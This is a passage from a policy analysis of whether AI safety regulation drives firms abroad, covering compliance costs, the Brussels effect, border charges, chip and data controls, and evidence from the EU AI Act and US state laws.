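A saving of that size can change a firm's decision. The small firm in the first section had the same €300,000 cost and moved under a location-based rule, because moving left it with €50,000 a year. If automation reduces the compliance cost to €138,000, the firm keeps €62,000 of its €200,000 profit by staying, so it stays. Under a market-based rule, it keeps serving the market instead of leaving it. This assumes that AI doesn't reduce the cost of moving by as much, though it might for a firm whose main obstacle to moving is rewriting software.

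Automation does much less to reduce the costs that matter most to large developers. Under the same 60% assumption, the frontier developer's documentation cost would fall from $25 million to $11.5 million a year. But the developer would still lose the $38 million in sales from the two-week delay in the earlier example, unless it was waiting for paperwork.

Cheaper paperwork may also lead governments to ask for more of it. Ohm warns that legislators could write rules too complicated for people to follow, assuming that software will handle them. That would cancel some of the savings and make it easier for firms to hide violations.

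### Waiting until compliance is cheap

To account for the cost of compliance, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a law that requires permission to export the parameters of certain models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Experts now do much of the testing for this ability by hand, which a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to.

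The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to identify covered models with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% and be available to any company for at most $10,000 per model. These numbers are placeholders, not estimates of what such a test would cost.

If developers used a test that accurate on 1,000 models, five of them dangerous, it would catch nearly all five but also flag about ten harmless ones. Two-thirds of the flagged models would be harmless, and their developers might then need the expensive experts to prove it.

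The proposed trigger would cap compliance costs for every firm, while computing thresholds limit only which firms pay. It would therefore remove much of the reason for small firms to leave or stay below a threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier also argue that it would encourage companies to build compliance tools, because a market for them would open as soon as the law took effect.

The main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that a model that helps people make pathogens could appear years before a cheap test for detecting such models. The law would not apply in the meantime. They also note that someone could misuse the test by training a model to score as highly as possible on it.

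The evidence for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis suggests another problem. Firms develop cheaper ways to comply mainly when they have to comply, as Anthropic did after it committed to running classifiers. With a trigger, the rule takes effect only once a cheaper method exists, so firms aren't under that pressure while the method still needs developing. Outside vendors would still have a reason to build the test, but the large developers, who know most about testing their own models, would become subject to the rule if they built it.

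A fixed final date would restore some of the pressure, because the rule would then apply whether or not anyone had built the tool. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, it similarly set new dates instead of waiting for the late technical standards.

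## What keeps firms from leaving

Cheaper compliance removes one reason for a firm to leave. The firm may also stay because leaving could mean losing customers or access to chips, and because the rule may still apply to it abroad.

### Access to the European market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules in countries that don't require it. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a company facing a strict EU rule first decides whether to keep selling in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU version everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. The Brussels effect occurs when it stays and sells one version. This is the opposite of leakage because it also reduces risk in countries without the rule.

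Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect: a large market, a capable regulator, rules stricter than those elsewhere, demand that doesn't shrink much in response to them, and a product that is costly to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung applied these conditions to the draft AI Act and expected a Brussels effect for parts of it, such as the rules on medical devices and some worker-management software. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, examined the final Act and was much more doubtful.

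The EU market is large enough that few international suppliers would give it up. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the EU and the United States together account for more than half of AI spending. Fines based on worldwide revenue could still drive out a company with few European customers. The earlier formula gives a cut-off of 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.10, or 1.5% of worldwide revenue, using the AI Act's 3% maximum fine for general-purpose models, a 5% yearly chance of the full fine and a 10% profit margin. A company that earns a smaller share of its revenue in the EU would do better to leave.

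The EU's capacity to enforce its AI rules is less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung generally rated its regulators highly, but noted that the draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. The technical standards have since been delayed. Crum adds that the Act gives a company several chances to respond and fix a problem before it faces a fine. Patient enforcement gives firms little reason to leave the EU, but it also weakens their incentive to comply.

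Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to be stricter than American ones, and for high-risk systems they are. For the largest models, the rules are closer in strictness, since California requires regular reports on internal use and New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Almada points out that a company following the AI Act may not satisfy other countries' laws, so it can't always use its EU version worldwide.

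Demand is the condition on which consumers and businesses differ most. Few consumers would emigrate because a chatbot became more expensive, and they can't avoid the Act by buying from abroad because it covers imports. Businesses can move more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a manufacturer that uses AI to manage its workers. The draft Act regulated that AI but not the goods the factory made, so the firm could avoid the rules by moving the factory abroad and still sell to Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung thought firms would rarely move an existing factory for this reason, but that it might affect where they build the next one.

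### When one version is cheaper than two

The last condition, the cost of splitting a product, is where Crum disagrees most with the early forecast. Suppose a second version costs D a year to maintain. Selling the EU version everywhere costs V, the expense of complying for customers outside the EU, plus R, the profit lost because some of them prefer a product without the EU's restrictions. One version is cheaper if

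D > V + R.

The fixed cost of compliance doesn't appear, because the company has already paid it to stay in the EU.

If D is €4 million, R is €2 million and compliance costs €0.10 for each of 10 million customers outside the EU, then V + R is €3 million, which is less than D, and the company sells one version. If the rule requires staff to review decisions at a cost of €1 per customer, V + R is €12 million, which is more than D, and the company splits the product. So testing and documentation requirements should spread beyond the EU more readily than duties whose cost rises with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung reached a similar conclusion, and also expected rules that force a company to change a system early in its development to spread more readily.

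Crum argues that most AI products are easy to vary by country. Social networks and similar platforms are hard to divide by country because their users are connected to each other, but a business can swap one AI model for another with few side effects. Developers already make different smartphone apps for different countries.

Experience since 2023 mostly supports Crum. Companies have launched AI products in Europe late or without some features, which is a cheap way to split a product. Meta split its models with a licence clause. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that companies had long offered separate products in China. Splitting is harder when a rule affects how a model is trained, because the developer would have to train a second one. A safety test also covers a model wherever people use it, so Americans benefit from a test that a developer ran to meet EU rules.

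Privacy law shows that companies can vary a product by jurisdiction and still voluntarily extend some protections to users the law doesn't cover. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. But California passed a similar law in 2018, so the GDPR may not be the only reason.

Leakage could also fall if other countries copied the EU's law, since firms would have fewer lax places to go. That has happened less than EU officials hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to the EU's approach, but Canada's bill died when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and industry opposition had weakened parts of Brazil's. Crum expects regulators to watch each other and borrow what works, an approach known as experimentalist governance.

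### Laws that reach abroad

The AI Act applies to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere. An American company that uses a server in Texas to rank job applicants for a German employer therefore has the same duties as a German supplier. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the regulator someone to contact.

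Fines are harder to collect from companies with no European assets. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this problem as a game in stages. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

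Suppose a company earns €10 million a year in the regulated market, compliance costs €4 million and evasion costs €1 million. It keeps €6 million if it complies, €9 million if it evades without a penalty, and €3 million if it evades and pays a €6 million penalty. The company does better to evade if it thinks the chance of that penalty is below 50%, because at 50% evasion also leaves it with €6 million on average (9 − 6 × 0.5). Leaving is never its best option, so in this example the government risks more evasion but no withdrawal. New York City's law on hiring software seems to have resulted in partial evasion, or something close to it.

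Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes: national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for everyone (a "Brussels effect"), and complete fragmentation. They consider harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the near term, and expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data while cooperating selectively on other matters. They suggest that President Trump's 2025 order loosening federal AI policy may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. Moving would help a company escape a location-based rule, but not the AI Act if it kept its EU customers.

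American export law can apply to the technology itself, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to take its restricted models to Austria. A company could avoid exporting a model by training a new one in Vienna, but it would still need advanced chips, and the US government claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology.

### A charge at the border

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism extends a location-based rule to imports. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making them. The charge follows the price of EU emission permits, minus any carbon price the producer paid abroad. Importers pay less while European factories still receive some permits free, and the 2023 law phases in the full charge by 2034.

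The plant in the earlier carbon example emitted 100,000 tonnes a year, had to buy permits for half of that at €80 a tonne, and could save €4 million a year by moving abroad. Suppose it sells 70% of its output in the EU and would emit the same amount elsewhere. After a move, the charge would apply to 35,000 tonnes and cost €2.8 million a year. The saving would fall to €1.2 million, all from the 30% of output sold in other countries. A plant that sold everything in the EU would save nothing.

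The charge has other gaps. Its original form covers few products made from the listed materials, so a manufacturer could avoid it by importing finished machinery instead of steel. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which changes where the steel goes without reducing emissions.

An AI version would have to measure something less definite than tonnes of carbon. Customs officials would need to know which model lies behind a service, even if a customer-support tool in Dublin reaches a foreign model through several intermediaries. They would also need a common measure of how much testing and monitoring the model had received, and a way to credit oversight under foreign rules. A developer could game any simple measure, such as hours of testing.

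A charge also suits carbon better than AI oversight because carbon costs rise with output, while the cost of overseeing a frontier model is mostly fixed. A developer that earns $500 million and spends $25 million on compliance is spending 5% of its revenue on oversight. If it moved out of reach of a location-based rule, made a fifth of its sales in the regulated country and paid a 5% charge on them, it would owe $5 million and still save $20 million a year. If the country instead required full testing of any model sold there, the developer would have to spend the whole $25 million to keep those customers.

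For AI, a condition of sale works better than a border charge. The EU has chosen such a condition for high-risk systems, and importers will have to check that the foreign provider has completed the conformity assessment. A charge would be useful mainly for rules that depend on a firm's location, such as a testing requirement for domestic laboratories.

### Data, chips and data centres

Governments can also control the inputs a firm needs. Many privacy laws make it difficult to send personal data abroad, which gives firms a reason to process it locally. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of them had transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR's.

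| Group of countries | Extra data centres a year after a strict law | Change from the earlier average | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.7 | +21% | No |
| More consumer-facing industries | 1.3 | +33% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Fewer consumer-facing industries | 0.1 | +3% | No |
| Richer half | 1.0 | +22% | Only at the 10% level |

The increase appeared where firms probably handle the most personal data. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining centres, which don't use personal data, didn't change, so a general data-centre boom probably doesn't explain the increase. But after Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for testing several groups, the result remained statistically significant only when they also limited the influence of extreme values.

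Openings in neighbouring countries didn't fall, so the new centres don't seem to have been diverted from them. The test can't detect a shift between continents. Kässi and Lehdonvirta consider such a shift unlikely because distance from users slows a service down, but it wouldn't slow the training of a model, which doesn't involve responding to users.

A country can gain data centres while using less computing. Suppose that computing costs 1 per unit abroad and 1.5 at home, and that a law raises the share firms must do at home from 20% to 50%. The average price rises from 1.10 to 1.25. If each 1% rise in price reduces use by about 2%, total use falls from 100 units to 77, while computing at home rises from 20 units to 39. Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms did less computing after the GDPR, which is consistent with this fall in total use. A data-transfer rule can therefore limit the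 relocation of AI services that depend on personal data, but it makes them more expensive.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly for national security. The controls also make China less attractive as a place to move a training run. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and allowed larger quantities for companies that met security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A similar rule could require safety testing in return for chips, which would extend the requirement to developers in countries with no AI law. Smuggling would weaken such a rule. Nvidia processors have reached China despite the ban, according to Rainey (2026), *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*.

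On 20 November 2026 President Trump proposed discouraging relocation directly with "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump singled out a planned project in Finland but didn't say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would begin. Trump also admitted he hadn't told officials about it. No order or bill appears to have followed by early December.

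A tax on American companies that build data centers abroad would reduce leakage from American location-based rules, though Trump's stated aims were to keep jobs at home and stay ahead of China. The large firm in the first section moved because a two-month delay cost it about 33 million euros a year and moving cost only 20 million. A tax of 15 million a year would raise the cost of moving to 35 million, so the firm would stay. The firm might avoid the tax by renting computing power from a foreign owner, and foreign developers wouldn't owe it. American companies also have reasons to build abroad that are unrelated to oversight. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) describes local opposition in the United States that has blocked building permits.

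### Shared rules

If every country had the same rule, a firm could not escape it by moving. But each government has a reason to keep its own rules looser, as Jia and colleagues concluded about venture capital. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the reward for looser rules is brief, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That argument concerns national leads in technology, though, and a government may also want the jobs and tax revenue.

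Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

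In Fowlie's simplest model, the leakage rate depends only on how many competing firms remain exempt. If u firms are exempt, the rate is u / (u + 1), so covering nine of ten firms instead of one lowers it only from 0.9 to 0.5. The wider rule achieves nine times the net reduction, so partial agreement is worth having. But the model suggests that an agreement without the United States or China would still leak heavily, even if every other country joined.

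Recent diplomacy gives only modest grounds for optimism. China and all EU members backed a statement on AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) thinks smaller clubs of countries with similar interests are more plausible than a global agreement. Competition authorities set a precedent when they aligned their merger rules after companies found that a single country could block a worldwide deal.

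China regulates AI more than warnings about AI competition imply. It regulated recommendation algorithms in early 2022, before the EU finished its AI Act. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to obtain training data lawfully. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An American developer that moved to China and served the public there would exchange one set of duties for another, and Chinese chatbot companies already pay for much of this oversight.

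The Chinese rules are also market-based, but they have different aims from the European and American ones. The security assessment is largely about political content. The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and products not offered to that public. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally, or develop one only for foreign customers, without falling under them. Western laws are also weakest on internal use, so an agreement that only matched existing national rules would leave much of it uncovered.

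## How AI firms have responded to the EU AI Act and US state laws

Companies began warning that they might leave Europe while the AI Act was still a draft, and researchers have since looked for signs that they left. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its main duties taking effect later. So most of the evidence shows how firms reacted to the law before it required anything of them.

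### What firms said they would do

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if unable to comply with the Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave (Reuters 2023, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*). DW (2023) quotes Altman as saying he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back".

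A threat like this is easy to make and may lead lawmakers to weaken a draft law, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do under the final law. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich and signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both kept offering their chatbots in Europe.

Start-ups have less influence over legislation than OpenAI, and moving costs them less. In late 2022, appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* asked 113 companies in six EU countries how they would respond to the Act. The report's summary says 16% would consider stopping AI development or moving it out of the EU, but the body gives a figure of around 12%. The difference may arise because companies could choose several answers. They gave 142 in total, so 18 replies would be 16% of the companies but 13% of the answers. Either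 way, this is fewer than 20 companies, and the survey doesn't show how many were considering moving and how many were considering stopping.

The sample probably leaned towards critics of the Act. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, distributed the questionnaire through national AI associations, whose leaders signed a foreword warning that Europe would lose its "innovative power in AI". Companies with a complaint also had more reason to reply. About a third of respondents had not looked into the Act before the survey.

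The companies also assessed their own products, and between 33% and 50% judged them high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. If many of them were wrong, they were considering a move to avoid duties that would not have applied to them.

The cost estimates have a similar weakness. Of the 63 companies that gave one, half named a figure between about €160,000 and €330,000. The questionnaire had just shown them the EU's own estimates of €159,000 to €330,050, so many may have repeated the official range.

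The survey's most concrete evidence came from the 15 venture capital firms that appliedAI also questioned. One said it had "flipped" its first major investment in a high-risk European AI company to the United States because of the risk of such rules. In a flip, the owners create a new parent company abroad, and the original company becomes its subsidiary. Another advised start-ups to set up an American parent to hold their intellectual property.

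Some companies considered changing products instead of countries. A health start-up developing software to warn hospital staff of rising pressure in patients' brains said it was seriously considering dropping its high-risk work and concentrating on its products for music and other creative arts. The AI Act would have added to the burden of existing medical-device rules, which already required a certificate that would cost the company €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about a year.

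### Why start-ups move

The European Investment Bank's later study, *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), drew on interviews with founders who had actually moved their companies. The consultancy EY contacted 440 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology, and the bank used 71 of the 91 resulting interviews. Of these 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to Britain and three elsewhere.

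Founders mainly wanted larger markets and more funding. Regulation, talent and support networks were among the other reasons they cited most often. Their complaints about regulation went well beyond AI rules and included monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory notaries, strict employment law and the GDPR. Many also saw the AI Act as slowing experiments and adding compliance work.

The most common trigger for moving was investors' preference for American companies. In 11 cases an investor asked the company to move, and other founders expected the same request in a later funding round. Investors prefer American companies partly because they know American law well, so regulation has some influence, but through company law rather than AI oversight.

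All 71 companies moved only part of their operations to the US. They typically created an American parent company and hired salespeople there, while engineers and researchers stayed in the EU. Some of the parent companies were little more than shells. The AI Act still applies to a company that moves this way if it sells to Europeans. A rule based on where development takes place would also still apply, because the developers haven't moved.

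The study can't show how many companies regulation drives out because its interviews included almost no one who stayed. The European Investment Bank also acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. But companies were leaving well before the AI Act. The bank cites a finding that nearly 30% of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act.

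### New companies and AI use

The strongest evidence for the view that the Act drove activity away comes from counts of new companies. Crunchbase, a commercial database, lists more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. A difference-in-differences comparison of these records shows that the number of new AI companies in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. The result also holds in checks that include the rest of the world.

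The fall is relative to the United States, so the number of European start-ups could have been rising. If each market had 100 new AI companies a year before the proposal, and afterwards the EU had 130 and the United States 180, the estimate would be a loss of 50 European companies a year, even though the EU had gained 30.

An American boom of this kind is a serious possibility. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the investment that followed went to companies in California. Europe also faced an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Both events happened soon after the Act was proposed, and either could have produced the gap without it. The database may also widen the measured gap, because it often lists companies only after they have raised money, which takes longer where capital is scarce.

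A comparison between industries, like the one Jin and colleagues made for the GDPR, would be more convincing. It would show whether the number of start-ups in hiring, education and medicine, where the Act places its heaviest duties, fell relative to other European AI start-ups. If the number fell equally across all industries, the Act would be a less likely cause.

In a study of medical products, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared patents, venture funding and approvals of AI medical devices before and after the Act was announced. They found no significant and lasting change, except in data from the OECD. In *The AI Act, one year on*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, P.Sol. concludes from their results that the feared exodus hasn't yet appeared in the figures. But medical devices are a weak test, because their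 makers already had to obtain certificates and their duties under the Act take effect last.

Estimates of AI use by ordinary businesses are weaker still. In a master's thesis, *AI in Business*, Ion (2025) compared France with Britain, which has no general AI law, and concluded that adoption was on average 35 percentage points lower where such a law existed. The Act had been in force for less than a year and had required almost nothing of companies that merely use AI, so it can hardly have had such a large effect. Comparing only two countries also can't separate the Act's effect from that of anything else that changed in one of them. Ion advises caution for the first reason.

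### Patents

The broadest study of whether EU rules reduce innovation, a London School of Economics discussion paper titled *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reached the opposite conclusion from the start-up counts. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) counted applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU measures, including the GDPR and the AI Act. To test quality, they then counted only the patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries.

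| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, 2015–17 to 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Privacy technology, cross-border patents only | 70.9% | 44.2% | Not given |
| Core AI, 2016–20 to 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |
| Core AI, cross-border patents only | 126.7% | 104.9% | Not given |

EU patents in AI grew faster than American ones, though slightly more slowly than those from the rest of the world. But the comparison's only data from after the proposal is from 2021, and the Commission published its draft nearly four months into that year. Companies also apply for patents on research they have already done, so the comparison mostly shows how quickly AI research was growing before anyone could react to the Act.

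Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control for the EU's share of AI patents, with half the weight on the United States and the rest on the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland. The EU's actual share ended up 3.8 percentage points higher than the control's. They then repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries as if that country had proposed the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.58, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

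With 12 places in the ranking, even first place gives a p-value of 1/12, or about 0.08, so no result could have passed the usual 5% test. The insignificant result is therefore poor evidence about whether the Act had an effect.

The EU also paired the AI Act with industrial policy, including the €43 billion Chips Act. The timing of its regulation and spending matched so closely (a correlation above 0.95) that Tomić and Dragičević couldn't separate their effects. They attribute the growth in AI patents to the whole package. A government that copied the rules without the money might not see the same growth.

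The GDPR's effect is easier to isolate, because the EU introduced it without a matching subsidy programme. European privacy patents grew 24.8 points less than American ones, but European cross-border privacy patents grew 26.7 points more than their American counterparts. Tomić and Dragičević interpret this to mean that the law discouraged trivial patents and preserved valuable ones.

However, the quality filter may favour Europe. An invention by researchers in Paris, Munich and Amsterdam passes it, but one by researchers in Boston, Austin and Seattle does not. If European countries began working together more, the count of "high-quality" European patents would rise even if the inventions were no better. The synthetic control, which doesn't use the filter, put the EU 4.6 points below its expected share of privacy patents, with a p-value of 0.25.

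The privacy group of patents consists of computer security and cryptography, which companies need to comply with the GDPR. An increase in these patents would support the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that firms invent what a rule requires, but it wouldn't show whether the law discouraged products that depend on personal data, such as the apps that Janßen and colleagues counted.

Tomić and Dragičević attribute about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending, as a share of the economy, to regulation. Capital markets, the mix of industries and public research budgets each explain far more. But their measure of regulation is an OECD index of how far general rules restrict competition in product markets, which doesn't cover the GDPR or the AI Act, and their data end in 2023, before the AI Act became law. Their result is evidence that Europe's research gap has older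 causes, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of AI rules.

Tomić and Dragičević also tested whether Europe loses its AI researchers to America. In 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed about 98 AI patents to European applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed about 77 to American ones. They conclude that talent flows towards Europe. But the data record where an inventor lives, so a French researcher who has moved to San Francisco counts as American. The figures therefore can't detect the kind of move that worries people about a brain drain.

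### Share prices

Investors' reactions to the EU AI Act suggest which companies they expected to cope best. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an event study published as an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that companies with both a deep presence in the EU and fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience. Company size, lobbying and general exposure to foreign markets did not explain the effect.

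The result measures the difference between companies, so it doesn't show that the Act raised any company's value. If shares in the well-placed companies fell by 0.5% and shares in the others fell by 1.5%, the well-placed companies' return would be one percentage point higher even though all of them had lost value. Investors may also have reacted before the official proposal, because the press obtained a leaked draft about a week earlier. The 2021 text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so investors were not judging the duties that frontier developers now face.

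The working paper also found a change in behaviour consistent with the share prices. Companies with deep roots in the EU and growing AI staff earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors were less established in Europe. This is the opposite of leaving the EU, and it resembles the concentration among website vendors after the GDPR.

The fall in new companies and the growth in patents may be compatible. Established companies and universities apply for most patents, and they can spread the cost of compliance over many products, while a founder deciding whether to start a company can't. A rule could therefore discourage new companies while research at existing ones continued to grow. The studies are too weak to confirm this explanation, but they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

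None of them measures leakage, either. A founder who would have opened a start-up in Lyon might have dropped the idea, or might have opened it in New York and still sold to French customers, who would be equally protected. To estimate leakage, a researcher would need to follow founders and products across borders, and nobody has yet done so for the AI Act.

More direct evidence suggests that companies are preparing to comply. The Commission's helpdesk for the Act received more than 12,000 enquiries in six months, according to P.Sol. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. A company that mentions the Act may not have changed its systems, but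 one planning to leave the European market would have less reason to discuss it.

### American state laws

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill stricter than the later SB 53, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the warning was never tested. California adopted SB 53 a year later, with Anthropic's public support.

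No frontier developer appears to have moved its offices or training, or kept a model from Californians, because of SB 53. In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI committed to staying in California as part of its agreement with the state's attorney general over its corporate restructuring. OpenAI had a reason unrelated to AI safety to make that promise, but the promise would have been odd if SB 53 had been a serious burden.

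The absence of moves is unsurprising, since the law has no territorial limit and adds little to the largest developers' costs.

Developers train many of their largest models outside California for reasons other than avoiding regulation. xAI built its main data centre in Memphis, OpenAI's partners built one in Abilene, Texas, and Meta chose rural Louisiana. All three projects began before Newsom signed SB 53, and the companies needed land and large amounts of electricity quickly. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If electricity costs $100 less per megawatt-hour in Texas than in California, the company saves about $88 million a year, three and a half times the $25 million assumed earlier for a large developer's compliance programme.

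Companies have also moved their headquarters for other reasons. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X, which later merged with xAI, would move theirs from California to Texas. He blamed a new California law on how schools handle pupils' gender identity.

New York's RAISE Act hasn't taken effect, so companies have had little time to respond. But in November 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill and before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, Anthropic announced plans for data centres in New York and Texas. Building in New York would add little to Anthropic's duties under the law, which would already cover the company because it serves customers there.

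Companies have put more visible effort into changing or challenging state laws than into avoiding them. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Political spending and lawsuits make sense when moving wouldn't exempt a company from a law, since defeating the law saves the whole cost of complying.

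## Estimating the effects of AI safety mandates

No published study shows how much activity an AI safety mandate would push elsewhere, because nobody has followed firms and customers for several years after one took effect. The figures in this section are the author's own estimates, which combine results from pollution control, banking, data protection and the first AI rules with assumptions that readers may want to replace.

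The estimates cover four kinds of mandate over five years:

- **Publication and incident reporting.** Frontier developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, as in California.
- **Conformity duties.** Suppliers of high-risk systems document and check them before sale, as the EU will require.
- **Outside testing.** An independent body must test or approve a frontier model before its release.
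- **Training limits.** A government caps how much developers may train, or how capable their models may become.

No American or European law yet requires outside approval before every frontier release or limits training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes versions of both. It calls for mandatory testing and for a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

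### Costs and closest parallels

The earlier compliance examples give the costs of publication and conformity duties. Outside testing mainly delays a large developer's releases. If a new model adds $1 billion a year in sales, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay costs 6/52 of that, or $115 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, this is 1.2% of revenue, or 3.5% if it releases three such models a year.

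A training limit reduces research rather than adding paperwork. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a developer's computing that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, a cut of about 70%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the developer could sell more use of its existing models for a while.

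| Mandate | Cost to the firm | Can the work move? | Type of rule | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reporting | 0.2% to 5% of revenue | Yes, but moving alone saves nothing | Mostly market-based | Audits under Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Conformity duties | 10% to 15% of revenue for a one-product supplier, about 1% for a larger one | Yes, but moving alone saves nothing | Market-based | GDPR and New York City's hiring-software law |
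| Outside testing | 1.2% to 3.5% of revenue, nearly all from delay | A release can move, and internal use may need no approval | Market-based | California's permits for driverless cars |
| Training limits | About 70% of capability research | With difficulty, because data centres are expensive and researchers cluster | Location-based | British capital requirements for banks |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) compares outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits monitoring well, but driverless-car permits are closer to approval before release, because bank supervisors don't normally approve each product. The British capital rules resemble a training limit because they restricted domestic banks' activity while exempt foreign branches were not restricted. A country could make a training limit market-based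 by also banning the sale of any model whose training exceeds it.

### Ranges over five years

Estimates for publication, conformity and testing rules start from 100 units of use of the covered systems, including the developer's own use. Estimates for training limits start from 100 units of capability research by the covered developers.

The responses are those described at the start, and each unit of activity that leaves counts once. Relocation counts only if it moves the work outside the rule's reach, and withdrawal counts only if nothing outside the rule replaces the activity. Reclassification includes keeping a model in-house, and switching includes rival developers taking up the activity outside the rule. If a customer moves to another regulated product, the activity hasn't left. Cost reduction is the fall in compliance cost by the end of the five years.

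| Mandate (low / central / high) | Relocation | Withdrawal | Reclassification or internal use | Customer switching | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reporting | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 10 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 30% / 50% / 70% |
| Conformity duties | 0 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 4 / 12 | 5 / 15 / 40 | 1 / 2 / 8 | 20% / 40% / 60% |
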